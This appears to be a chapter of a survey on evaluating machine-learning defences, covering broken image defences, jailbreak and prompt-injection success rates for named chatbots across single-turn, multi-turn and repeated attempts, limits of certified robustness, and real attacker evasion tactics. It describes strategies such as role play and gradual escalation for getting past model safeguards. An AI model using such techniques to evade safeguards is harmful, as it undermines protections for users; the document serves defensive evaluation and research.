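A tester can also stop too early. One detector ran the network many times with random parts switched off, and flagged an image if the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on the network and detector together failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. They then changed the loss function and fooled it 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attack, they could have truthfully reported that the detector survived an adaptive attack. It was the only detector they considered "not completely broken", because on CIFAR-10 it forced attackers to make changes about five times larger, though still invisible to people.

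A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. The defences' developers claimed robustness against fully informed attackers, without a proof. Many had taken the failure of strong gradient-following attacks as evidence of robustness. In seven of the nine cases, those attacks had failed because the defence hid or distorted the gradient. After Athalye and colleagues repaired the attacks, accuracy fell to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven. The seventh, tested on handwritten digits, kept 55% accuracy.

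Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of hidden gradients and warned that the list might miss some cases. But other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that it isn't proof. They studied defences that add random noise inside the network. These defences often owe most of their apparent robustness to hidden gradients.

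By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen they examined, using well-known techniques. Developers had often tested their defence with an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier one, without working out what needed to change. Some had combined their defence with adversarial training, but had trained on images from an attack that didn't reliably find errors. Many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. The developers of twelve defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply.

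Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they tested, but they chose the papers to illustrate different ideas, so their result can't be used to estimate how often defences fail. Croce and Hein's wider test with AutoAttack is a better guide. It suggests that a buyer of an image model in that period should have expected its published robustness figure to drop a little under better attacks, with perhaps a one-in-four chance of a drop of more than ten percentage points.

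### Single prompts and conversations

Tests of language models have a similar record. In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, re-tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections and raised the attack success rate above 90% for most of them. The rates originally reported for most of the 12 were near zero.

Testers can get very different results by letting the attacker continue after a refusal. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared single-turn attacks (one prompt and one reply) with multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker can adapt over a conversation. It tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, with 2,006 single prompts for each model, or 30,090 in all. The multi-turn test had 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations.

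Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single-turn attacks and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
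| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

SC Media, a security news site, points out that Amazon's three Nova models were the only ones that did better under multi-turn attack than under single-turn attack. GPT-5.4 did better than Nova 2 Lite in the single-turn tests but worse in the multi-turn tests, so a buyer who saw only one set of results would choose a different model depending on which set it was.

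The difference between the columns reflects more than the effect of conversation. The single-turn test used fixed prompt templates, while the multi-turn test used conversational strategies such as role play and gradual escalation. Conley and Chang's team also picked some prompts for their high success rates. If those prompts were especially effective against the Nova models, that could explain part of the reversal.

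The multi-turn figures are also less precise than they look. Each model faced an average of about 466 attacks across only about 97 conversations. Conley and Chang calculate the margin of error as if every attack were independent, which gives GPT-5.4 about ±4 percentage points. But attacks in the same conversation share a history, so the true margin is probably wider. It would be about ±9 points if each conversation counted as only one observation. The jump for Gemini 3 Pro is far too large for this to matter, but the order of the five Claude models, which all scored between 11% and 16%, could easily change.

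Cisco, where Conley and Chang work, sells security products for AI. In its blog post on the study, Cisco concludes that protection has to come from outside the model, for example from filters and monitoring, and says the findings will inform its product Cisco AI Defense. The study tested models without such additions, so its results don't show how much they help. In the study's subtitle, frontier models "collapse" under repeated pressure, a description that fits Gemini 3 Pro much better than the seven models whose two rates differed by no more than 15 points. But the commercial interest doesn't undermine the main result, that a low single-turn rate is a poor guide to how well a model resists attacks in conversation.

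### One attempt and a hundred attempts

Even an attacker who learns nothing from refusals can gain a lot by trying repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With a 1% success rate per attempt, that chance is about 63% over 100 attempts.

Attempts are often not independent. If an attacker sends the same prompt to a model that always gives the same reply, 100 attempts are no better than one. Targets also differ in difficulty. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time on a tenth of a company's tasks and never on the rest. The average success rate per attempt is still 1%, but after 100 attempts on every task, the attacker will have succeeded on only about 10% of the tasks. In both cases the formula overestimates the attacker's chances. It can also underestimate them, because a skilled attacker uses each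 refusal to improve the next attempt.

Some developers report results for different numbers of attack attempts in their system cards, the documents on capabilities and safety tests released with new models. The news site VentureBeat compared system cards and found that Anthropic's May 2026 card did this for prompt injection, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time on the first attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The table compares these figures with results for three earlier Claude models. The Opus 4.5 results come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and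 the Opus 4.6 results come from VentureBeat. The last column shows what the formula predicts from the first-attempt success rate.

| Model and test | First attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, same benchmark as Opus 5 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
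| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |

The tests differ, so only the last two rows allow a direct comparison between models. In every row the measured rate is below the prediction, which suggests that some targets were much harder than others. If attempts were independent, attackers would have reached 78.6% against Opus 4.6 by about the eighth attempt, but they needed 200.

The most relevant success rate is the one for the number of attempts closest to what a real attacker could make. Someone who has to plant text in a company's own files may get one chance, while someone who can email the company's assistant may get hundreds. The Opus 5 figures stop at 15 attempts, but they limit what the rate could be at 100. It can't be below 2.0%, the rate at 15, because the first 15 attempts are among the 100. If the attacker doesn't learn between attempts, it also can't exceed 1 − 0.98^(100/15),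 or about 13%, however much the targets differ in difficulty, but an attacker who learns could exceed that.

Test results also depend on the product tested. In a restricted coding environment, Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface, it failed 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts, or 57.1% with added safeguards. A company that wants an assistant to click through web pages can't rely on the coding result.

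For web browsing, the Opus 5 card reports no successful attacks in 129 test scenarios. The Decoder covered this result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of those that customers will meet, the true failure rate could be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The result also applies only to attackers like those in the test.

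Anthropic's card also ranks Anthropic's own models first. The best rival, Meta's Muse Spark, had an attack success rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol had 20.0%. Gray Swan supplied the benchmark, which makes the ranking more credible than a purely internal comparison, but a buyer would still want someone else to repeat the test.

### The argument that nobody can measure progress

Rando and colleagues argue that researchers can no longer tell reliably whether defences are getting better. Their group includes Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who helped to break the image defences. The group says that even resistance to tiny changes in images remains largely unsolved after a decade of work, although that problem has a fixed set of allowed changes and a simple score, both of which are missing for chatbots.

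They add that developers update closed models without announcing it, so a second team may unknowingly test a different system from the first. Outsiders often can't tell which part of a product stopped an attack. A model can also reduce attack success to zero by refusing every request, so testers have to measure its usefulness too, which is hard because people use chatbots for too many things for one test to cover.

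Rando and colleagues discuss several opposing views, including that the field looks less successful because it has moved from a simplified exercise to real security problems. They don't rebut this view, and don't need to, because a problem can be both more realistic and harder to measure.

Another argument is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than errors on images. An image model has to recognise guacamole in some pictures and not in others, whereas a chatbot should never explain how to build explosives. Rando and colleagues reply that people can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. Some researchers hope to detect forbidden behaviour from a model's internal signals, but similar methods for detecting adversarial images failed when Carlini and Wagner attacked them.

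Companies may also argue that layers of safeguards make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues agree that layers protect users, but object that complex and secret systems are hard for outsiders to test. They also respond to the claim that newer models are harder to attack, arguing that average resistance may have improved while worst-case resistance has barely changed.

The evidence for better average resistance is now fairly strong. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0% on the same benchmark. Davies's testers took hours, up from minutes, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for two of the four models it tested. Prompt injection is also easier to measure than harmful text. As Rando and colleagues acknowledge, the attacker often has a clear goal, such as getting an assistant to send an email, and a tester can check whether the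 assistant sent it.

Results for the worst case are less encouraging. Dziemian (2026), writing for Gray Swan, reports on a contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 leading models of early 2026 and succeeded against every model. The contest took place before Opus 5 came out.

The claim in the paper's title, that the field "is not making any progress", is therefore too strong for a defender who cares how much time and effort an attack takes. Making an attack take hours instead of minutes is progress for a company whose attackers want quick money. The narrower claim, that nobody has shown much improvement against the strongest attackers, fits the evidence well, and it is the one that matters to a developer trying to stop its model from helping with a biological weapon.

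### Why adversarial training held up

Adversarial training is the best counterexample to general pessimism about testing. Athalye and colleagues found that two of the nine defences they examined did not hide gradients, and both were forms of adversarial training. The version by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε of about 8, and the new attacks did not refute its developers' claims. The same method later scored only slightly lower against AutoAttack.

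Part of the explanation is that the method trains the network to withstand a strong attack instead of trying to block it. Mądry and colleagues had also tested for all five signs of hidden gradients before Athalye and colleagues published their list. They claimed much less than many other developers did. Their network classified fewer than half of the attacked images correctly, which is hardly secure, but its users knew roughly how secure it was.

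However, not every version of the method is robust. The other version generated some of its training images in advance on a different network, and otherwise used one-step attacks to save time. Its accuracy was only 15%, even though Athalye and colleagues allowed changes half as large.

Adversarial training for language models lacks these advantages. Rando and colleagues point out that developers mostly train on attacks they already know, because no program can reliably find the strongest prompt. The image results also became trustworthy because researchers could download a fixed network, attack it for years and agree on what counted as an error. A developer could offer something similar by keeping one version of a chatbot and its filters available to outside testers for a year and publishing a running count of successful attacks. By the end of that year, though, most customers would probably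 be using a newer version.

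## Do certificates cover the attacks defenders face?

A better attack can't lower a model's certified accuracy, so certificates don't have the main weakness of attack tests. But each certificate holds only within a stated distance of one input, and many attackers have no reason to stay that close.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that today's certificates may provide more "security theater" than security. They develop certification methods themselves and want these methods to succeed.

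### Certificates for wrong labels

Cullen and colleagues point out that a certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that the model labels differently. Researchers often describe it as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but that is accurate only if the model's label is correct and nobody has altered the input yet. A company can't check either condition on live inputs. If an attacker has already altered a malicious file so that the model labels it harmless, the radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest file that the model would label malicious.

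Their extreme example is a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same label, with a vote share of 75%. With randomized smoothing and σ = 0.5, the formula from the earlier section gives every input a certified radius of 0.34, although the classifier detects nothing.

Certified accuracy partly solves this problem because it counts only correct labels. The constant classifier would score 10% on ten equally common classes. But security data are rarely so balanced. If 950 of 1,000 test files are harmless, a detector that calls every file harmless has a certified accuracy of 95% and catches no malware. A buyer should therefore ask for certified accuracy on the malicious files alone.

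Rejecting inputs that lack a certificate of radius ε stops attackers who can't move an input further than ε. An attacker who can make larger changes may move the input well inside the wrong class. Suppose an image lies 0.3 from the boundary between two classes. Moving it 0.8 straight across the boundary puts it 0.5 beyond, where the wrong label can have a larger certified radius than the right one had. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) demonstrated this kind of attack, using large changes to produce adversarial examples with "spoofed" certificates, which are mathematically sound but certify the wrong label.

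The check still makes the attack harder. Two certified regions with different labels can't overlap, so the attacker has to move the input by at least the sum of their radii. If the original input has a certified radius of 0.5 and the system accepts only inputs with a radius of at least 0.5, the attacker has to move it by at least 1. Cullen and colleagues argue that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information defenders can act on. Their claim is about right if attackers can make large changes, but too pessimistic if attackers have to keep their changes small.

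### Certificates as a guide for attackers

An attacker can also use certificates to find adversarial examples more efficiently. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Et Tu Certifications*, built a two-stage attack that does this. The certificate for the current image rules out any change of label within its radius, so the attacker jumps just beyond it. Once the label changes, the attacker uses the certificate for the wrong label to move back towards the original image while keeping that label. For example, if the altered image lies 0.9 from the original and its wrong label has a certified radius of 0.25, the attacker can move straight to about 0.65 from the original.

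This attack produced such minimal changes 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of a change by more than 10%. *Et Tu Certifications* therefore recommends treating certificates and vote shares as highly confidential.

Keeping certificates secret helps mainly against attackers who can only send queries. An attacker who has the model and knows the noise level can calculate the certificates, and even an approximate noise level lets the attack benefit from them. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, a defender should expect such an attacker. The certificates remain true during the attack, because every successful image lies outside the certified region. They help the attacker find a smaller change, which is useful for avoiding notice but matters little to someone willing to put a large sticker on a sign. Cullen and colleagues warn that using certificates may itself compromise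 security. Their warning applies best to a company that returns the radius with every answer, since a company that keeps its certificates internal reveals much less.

### The word "guarantee"

Cullen and colleagues also worry that a company may see no need for other protection if it believes it has a guarantee against adversarial examples. They compare this with differential privacy, a method that limits what published statistics can reveal about any one person, where a mathematical guarantee can end up being used as advertising.

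Cullen and colleagues agree that a partial guarantee is better than none, but think the way researchers present certificates is likely to create a false sense of security. They also say that managers and customers who don't know the conditions may rely on the results, even if researchers currently design these methods for technical users, who can be expected to read the conditions.

This part of their case is a prediction about people, and there is little experience to test it against, since few organisations used certified defences when Mangal and colleagues wrote in 2023. Clearer wording would also solve much of the problem, since a supplier can state the norm, the radius and the share of inputs certified at that radius. Even then, as Cullen and colleagues note, the radius may mean little to a buyer, because an ℓ2 distance of 2 from one input might include all the other ordinary inputs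 in some datasets and none in others.

### What an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers

A certificate in one norm gives some protection against an attacker who works in another, but the radius may shrink a great deal. For an input with d values, Cullen and colleagues show that a certificate of radius r_p in the ℓp norm rules out ℓq attacks only up to

$$r_q=\min\!\big(d^{\,1/q-1/p},\,1\big)\,r_p.$$

For an ℓ2 certificate and an attacker who may change every colour value a little (the ℓ∞ norm), this becomes r/√d. The table shows the result for two common image sizes. The ℓ2 radius is for colour values scaled from 0 to 1, and the attacker's changes are in steps of 1/255.

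| Colour image | Number of values | Change per value covered by an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 | ℓ2 radius needed to cover 8 steps per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32 pixels | 3,072 | 2.3 steps | 1.7 |
| 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 0.33 steps | 12.2 |

An ordinary image file can't store a third of a step. On the larger image, a one-step change to every value has an ℓ2 size of about 1.5, three times the certified radius. The certificate does cover one-step changes to any 11% of the values.

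Adding more noise wouldn't close the gap. With 100,000 noisy copies, the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ, so a radius of 12.2 would need σ of at least 3.2. The noise's standard deviation would then be more than three times the range from black to white, leaving hardly any trace of the picture.

Stickers fall outside the certificate for a different reason, because they change a few values a lot. Changing a single colour value from its minimum to its maximum has an ℓ2 size of 1, twice the certified radius. A white square of 10 by 10 pixels on a black area has a size of 17.3, although it covers only 0.2% of the larger image. Shifting the whole picture by a few pixels can also produce a very large ℓ2 change, though a person would barely notice the shift.

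The model may well withstand a particular sticker that falls outside the certified radius, but the defender would need an attack test or another kind of certificate to find out. Mangal and colleagues defend robustness within small norm balls as a minimum requirement. That requirement is reasonable for comparing models, but it doesn't help a company whose attackers use stickers.

### How attackers evade working systems

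The little evidence there is about real attackers shows them making large, crude changes. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, searched the logs of a commercial phishing detector that analyses images of web pages, including logos and login forms. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about 9,174 pages imitating 40 commonly targeted web domains, and sent them to human analysts. Two of the researchers looked through 4,600 of these pages to find 100 that might be deliberate attempts at evasion.

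| Method | Pages (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several overlapping or repeated forms or images | 10 |
| Background patterns | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

Some pages used several methods, so the counts add up to more than 100. Vassilev and colleagues give cropping, masking and blurring as examples of the methods, but at most 46 of the pages used any of those three. Another 23 lacked a logo, a company name or both.

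Even the mildest of these changes can be far too large for an ℓ2 certificate to cover. If a logo takes up 100 by 30 pixels and blurring changes each of its 9,000 colour values by a tenth of the full range, the change has an ℓ2 size of about 9.5, which is 19 times a certified radius of 0.5. Distance from an original page is a poor way to describe a phishing page with no logo, because that page isn't a slightly altered version of another one.

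An attack can also leave every pixel unchanged. In a 2021 contest that Apruzzese and colleagues describe, teams rewrote the code of ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors while keeping each page's appearance the same. Four teams succeeded with every page against every detector. A certificate on a page's pixels would not protect a detector that analyzes its code. Apruzzese and colleagues also mention an attack on the software that resizes images before they reach an object-recognition model. Resizing turned the picture into a different one, which the model labelled correctly. A certificate for that model would have held without preventing the attack.

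Attacks on face recognition show a similar pattern. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, when people were trying to claim pandemic unemployment benefits fraudulently. They wore masks, used deepfakes, or showed images or videos of other people, which meant showing the camera a different face and so replacing most of the image. US prosecutors later said that a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

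These samples have serious gaps. The phishing study covers one company, one month and only pages that made the detector uncertain. It couldn't include pages that the detector confidently called harmless, which would be the attackers' greatest successes. The researchers also chose examples by eye, so they could easily have missed changes too small to see. They admit that they can't rule out gradient-based methods even for the 100 pages they found, since only the attackers know how they made those pages. The 80,000 attempts at ID.me also include only those that somebody noticed, and the count doesn't show how many succeeded.

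In *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025) studied phishing messages that would be missing from the detector's logs. They collected the messages from five companies over ten months. Every message had passed all the security layers before recipients reported it, so the sample leaves out messages that also fooled the recipients.

Easy methods may also be common only because they still work. If defenders blocked them all, some attackers might start using gradients. The evidence therefore supports dealing with crude changes first, but it can't show that small, calculated changes will never matter.

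### Certificates for altered malware

Image norms suit malware badly. Inserting a single byte near the start of a file moves every later byte along by one position, so a comparison position by position finds differences almost everywhere. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, use edit distance instead, which counts the bytes that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one file into another. (Benjamin Rubinstein is a co-author of both this paper and the 2025 critique of certificates, which recommends more work of this kind.)

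The method is a form of randomized smoothing that deletes bytes instead of adding noise. It makes many copies of a file, deletes each byte with a fixed probability, and takes a vote on whether the copies look malicious. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, each copy of a 250,000-byte file keeps about 1,250 bytes.

If an attacker inserts or replaces 128 bytes, the chance that a copy contains none of them is 0.995^128, or about 53%. Such a copy could just as well have come from the original file, so its vote can't have changed. If every copy of the original counted as malicious, at least 53% still do after the attack, and the verdict stands. In general, with deletion probability p and a share μ of the votes for the winning label, the standard two-class version certifies up to

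$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\mu)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

edits of any kind. With p = 0.995, even a unanimous vote gives only 138. As in ordinary smoothing, the certificate holds with a stated confidence.

On one collection of Windows programs, the method had a certified accuracy of 91% at 128 bytes. The median certified radius was 137 bytes, or about 0.06% of a file's size. This is almost the maximum for that deletion rate, so a more confident network would hardly increase it. Huang and colleagues raised the median for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes by shifting the decision threshold. The method did worse on a second collection, with a median radius of 68 bytes and a clean accuracy of 86.9%, compared with 98.9% for the unprotected model.

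The perturbation set represents small, local edits well but unrestricted attacks poorly. Huang and colleagues ran a widely used set of hand-written detection rules on a sample of programs and found that fewer than 128 bytes triggered 83% of the matches. An attacker could therefore defeat most of those rules with edits that the certificate sometimes covers. When Huang and colleagues put no limit on the number of edits, four of six published attacks went well beyond the certifiable distance. In tests, four of the six attacks still succeeded least often against the smoothed model, but the proof does not guarantee that result.

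*Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) offers certificates that cover larger edits by limiting where the edits can be. Its method cuts a file into chunks, classifies each chunk separately and takes a vote. There are few enough chunks to count every vote, so the certificate has no sampling error.

Suppose a 100,000-byte file is split into 100 chunks of 1,000 bytes, of which 60 vote "malicious" and 40 vote "harmless". An attacker who overwrites 5,000 consecutive bytes can change at most six chunks. Even if all six votes switch to "harmless", "malicious" still wins by 54 to 46. An attacker who appends 19,000 bytes adds 19 chunks, and if they all vote "harmless", "malicious" wins by only 60 to 59. Appending 20,000 bytes can produce a tie.

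Malware authors can overwrite or add a block of bytes, and this certificate can cover thousands of bytes, while an edit-distance certificate covers hundreds. But an attacker can easily go beyond 19,000 bytes. A defender could respond by limiting file size or ignoring data after the end of the program, but this might block or misread some legitimate files. Huang and colleagues also criticize a similar method on the grounds that research on malware evasion rarely assumes a single altered block and many published attacks alter more than one.

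*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) targets metamorphic engines, which rewrite a program's instructions without changing what the program does. Its method works on 2,381 features of a file, such as byte counts and imported libraries, instead of the file's bytes. It divides the features into groups and makes 50 altered copies of them. In each copy, it sets a random 20% of the groups to zero and adds noise to 10% of the remaining features. It then classifies the file by a vote over the copies.

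The threat is realistic, but a defender can't tell from a radius in features how much rewriting an attacker can do, since one rewrite may change many features at once. The settings also give reason to doubt the proof. Any given feature reaches the classifier intact in 72% of the copies (80% of 90%). A classifier that relied heavily on that feature could change its answer in all of those copies, which is enough to overturn a unanimous vote. Vote shares alone therefore can't certify robustness to a change in even one feature. A sound certificate would need more information about the classifier or much heavier deletion.

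### Certificates for stickers

Voting on parts of an input also works against stickers and other patches on images. The certificate covers any patch up to a given size, whatever the attacker puts on it, which suits a physical sticker much better than an ℓ2 ball does.

For a photograph 224 pixels wide, a system could classify vertical strips 20 pixels wide, one starting at each pixel column and wrapping around at the edge. That gives 224 votes. A sticker 32 pixels wide touches at most 51 strips, whatever its height or pattern. If the correct label leads by more than 102 votes, the sticker can't change the result. But the classifier has to recognise the object from narrow strips, so many ordinary images may not produce such a lead.

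The defender also has to know how large the sticker will look. When a car halves its distance to a road sign, a 32-pixel sticker becomes about 64 pixels wide and touches up to 83 strips, so the correct label needs a lead of more than 166. A certificate for one patch doesn't cover several spread across a sign, and Vassilev and colleagues describe researchers fooling a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers. A patch certificate wouldn't have helped much at ID.me either, where a mask or a deepfake can replace the whole face.

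### Certificates for prompts

Certificates for language models have to deal with attackers who can type anything. SmoothLLM, an early defence with a formal certificate against jailbreaks, changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the model's responses. The idea is that a jailbreak may depend on its exact wording, while the model can still understand an ordinary request with a few typing errors.

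*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) points out that SmoothLLM's certificate assumes a jailbreak always fails once k or more of its characters have changed, which is rarely true. In tests with two known attack methods, success rates fell gradually as more characters changed, rather than dropping suddenly to zero. The paper therefore assumes only that the jailbreak still succeeds with a probability of at most ε after k or more changes (this ε is unrelated to the size of a change to an image).

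The difference can be large. Suppose a defence uses 11 independent copies and each has a 90% chance of containing at least k changed characters. If those changes always stop the jailbreak, the majority vote fails about 0.03% of the time. If the jailbreak survives them 20% of the time, each copy is guaranteed only a 72% chance of stopping it, and the vote may fail 5.8% of the time. An attacker who can send the same prompt 100 times, with the defence making new random changes each time, would then have up to a 99.7% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 3% if the changes always stopped the jailbreak.

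The newer assumption is more realistic, but its numbers come from tests of known attacks. An attacker can look for wording that stays clear despite typing errors, such as a role-play request. The result is therefore better described as a forecast about attacks like those already tested than as a proof against every prompt in a perturbation set.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) returns to a fixed perturbation set. Its method divides a prompt into a structural part that the attacker can't change and a payload that the attacker can, removes random pieces, and combines the model's answers to the resulting prompts. The certificate covers attacks that alter up to a set number of payload pieces (a bound in the ℓ0 norm). In tests on Llama-3, an open-weight model, the method reduced the success rate of gradient-based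 attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that rate.

In this kind of scheme, the guarantee depends heavily on how many pieces are altered. If each copy keeps a random 10 of 100 tokens, the chance that it contains none of 5 altered tokens is about 58%, so a result that was originally unanimous keeps its majority. With 20 altered tokens, the chance falls to about 10%, which is too low for the vote shares to guarantee that the result is unchanged.

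The number of altered words also doesn't measure how much the meaning has changed. Huang and colleagues give the examples "He likes cat" and "He hates cat", which differ by one word but need different labels in sentiment classification. If a certificate covered both, the model would have to give them the same label and get one wrong. A one-word change can also turn a harmless request to a chatbot into a dangerous one.

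The ℓ0 limit on changed words is realistic when an attacker can alter only a few words of a fixed form, as in a system that accepts short entries in set fields. It isn't realistic for an open chatbot, because a user can recast a request for a false accusation as a scene in a novel, which changes most of the words, and a stranger can plant instructions of any length the email allows.

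## What robustness costs in accuracy

Whether a defender picks a model for its results under attack or for its certificates, the model will usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs than an undefended one. Researchers disagree about whether better methods could remove this loss. The answer matters most to defenders who see few attacks, because they pay for robustness on every input and benefit from it on very few. (For language models, the comparable losses are needless refusals and, in systems such as CaMeL, unfinished tasks.)

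### A task with an unavoidable loss

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The task has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each input also has d weak features, which each follow a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

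A single weak feature barely helps predict the class, but thousands of them together predict it more reliably than the strong feature does. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average of the weak features is about 0.03 for class +1 and −0.03 for class −1, with a standard deviation of 0.01. A classifier that uses the sign of this average is right 99.87% of the time.

Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. That is enough to move the mean of every weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03, so the weak features look exactly as they would for the other class, though it is far too little to reverse the strong feature. The same classifier is now right 0.13% of the time.

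Giving more weight to the strong feature helps, but only at the expense of clean accuracy. If the strong feature is right with probability p and the classifier's clean error is at most δ, Tsipras and colleagues prove that

$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

With p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. The reason is a matter of counting:

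1. Take 1,000 ordinary inputs of class −1. In 50 of them, the strong feature wrongly points to +1 while the weak features point to −1.
2. Take 1,000 inputs of class +1 and let the attacker reverse the weak features. In 950 of them, the strong feature points to +1 and the weak features point to −1.
3. Nothing distinguishes these 950 attacked inputs from the 50 ordinary ones, so the classifier must label the same share of both groups +1.
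4. For 99% clean accuracy, the classifier can afford 10 errors on the 1,000 ordinary inputs. If it spends all of them on the group of 50, it labels 20% of that group +1.
5. It therefore labels 20% of the 950 attacked inputs correctly, which is 190 of the 1,000, or 19%.

At 96% clean accuracy, the limit on accuracy under attack rises to 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% with or without the attack. On this task, robustness therefore lowers clean accuracy by almost five percentage points. More training data can't reduce that loss, because the theorem applies even to a classifier whose designer knows the distribution exactly.

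Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern in experiments. Adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on handwritten digits, but it lowered clean accuracy with the full training sets.

### Well-separated images

The theorem depends on classes that overlap once the attacker has moved the inputs. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether real images overlap in this way. For each training image in CIFAR-10, they found the nearest image with a different label. The closest such pair differed by 0.212 in some colour value on a scale from 0 to 1, or 54 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale. An attacker with ε = 8 can move each colour value by at most 8 steps, so the two images' perturbation sets stay far apart. The other three image collections they tested gave similar results, apart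 from a handful of duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images.

Mangal and colleagues rely on the same kind of separation to argue that certification need not reduce accuracy. If the classes are at least 2r apart, giving each input the label of the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust to changes smaller than r, because an image that moves by less than r is still closer to its own class than to any other. Yang and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy is "not intrinsic" for such images and that current training methods cause it.

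But applying the rule requires the distance to every possible picture of a cat or a dog, and a developer has only the training set. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network labelled 99.8% of its training images correctly when they were unaltered and about 93% under attack. On new images, the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. The function it had learned was accurate and robust on the training images but didn't carry over to others. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap between training and new images without closing it. An ordinary network labelled 93.8% of the new images correctly when they were unaltered and none under attack.

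*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that a robust classifier can exist and still be impossible to learn from the available examples. It describes a family of tasks in which one easily altered feature determines the label. The other features also determine the label, but by a rule that differs from task to task. Every task has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, and a simple method learns to label unaltered inputs perfectly. Yet any learning method's robust accuracy, averaged across the family, is below 51%, hardly better than guessing.

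The two sides' proofs are compatible because they concern different kinds of data. For tiny changes to clear photographs, the measurements support Yang and colleagues. Security data may be closer to the task that Tsipras and colleagues studied, because malicious programs often share features with legitimate ones, and an attacker can copy more.

### More training data

If the difficulty lies in learning, more examples should help, and on images they do. Hu and colleagues trained one version of LipNeXt, their large Lipschitz-bounded network, with and without extra images from an image generator. They report that the extra images raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 88.2%, and certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 (about 0.42) from 43.3% to 54.9%. The images also allowed them to enlarge the network further. Without the extra images, larger networks had gained clean accuracy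 but lost certified accuracy.

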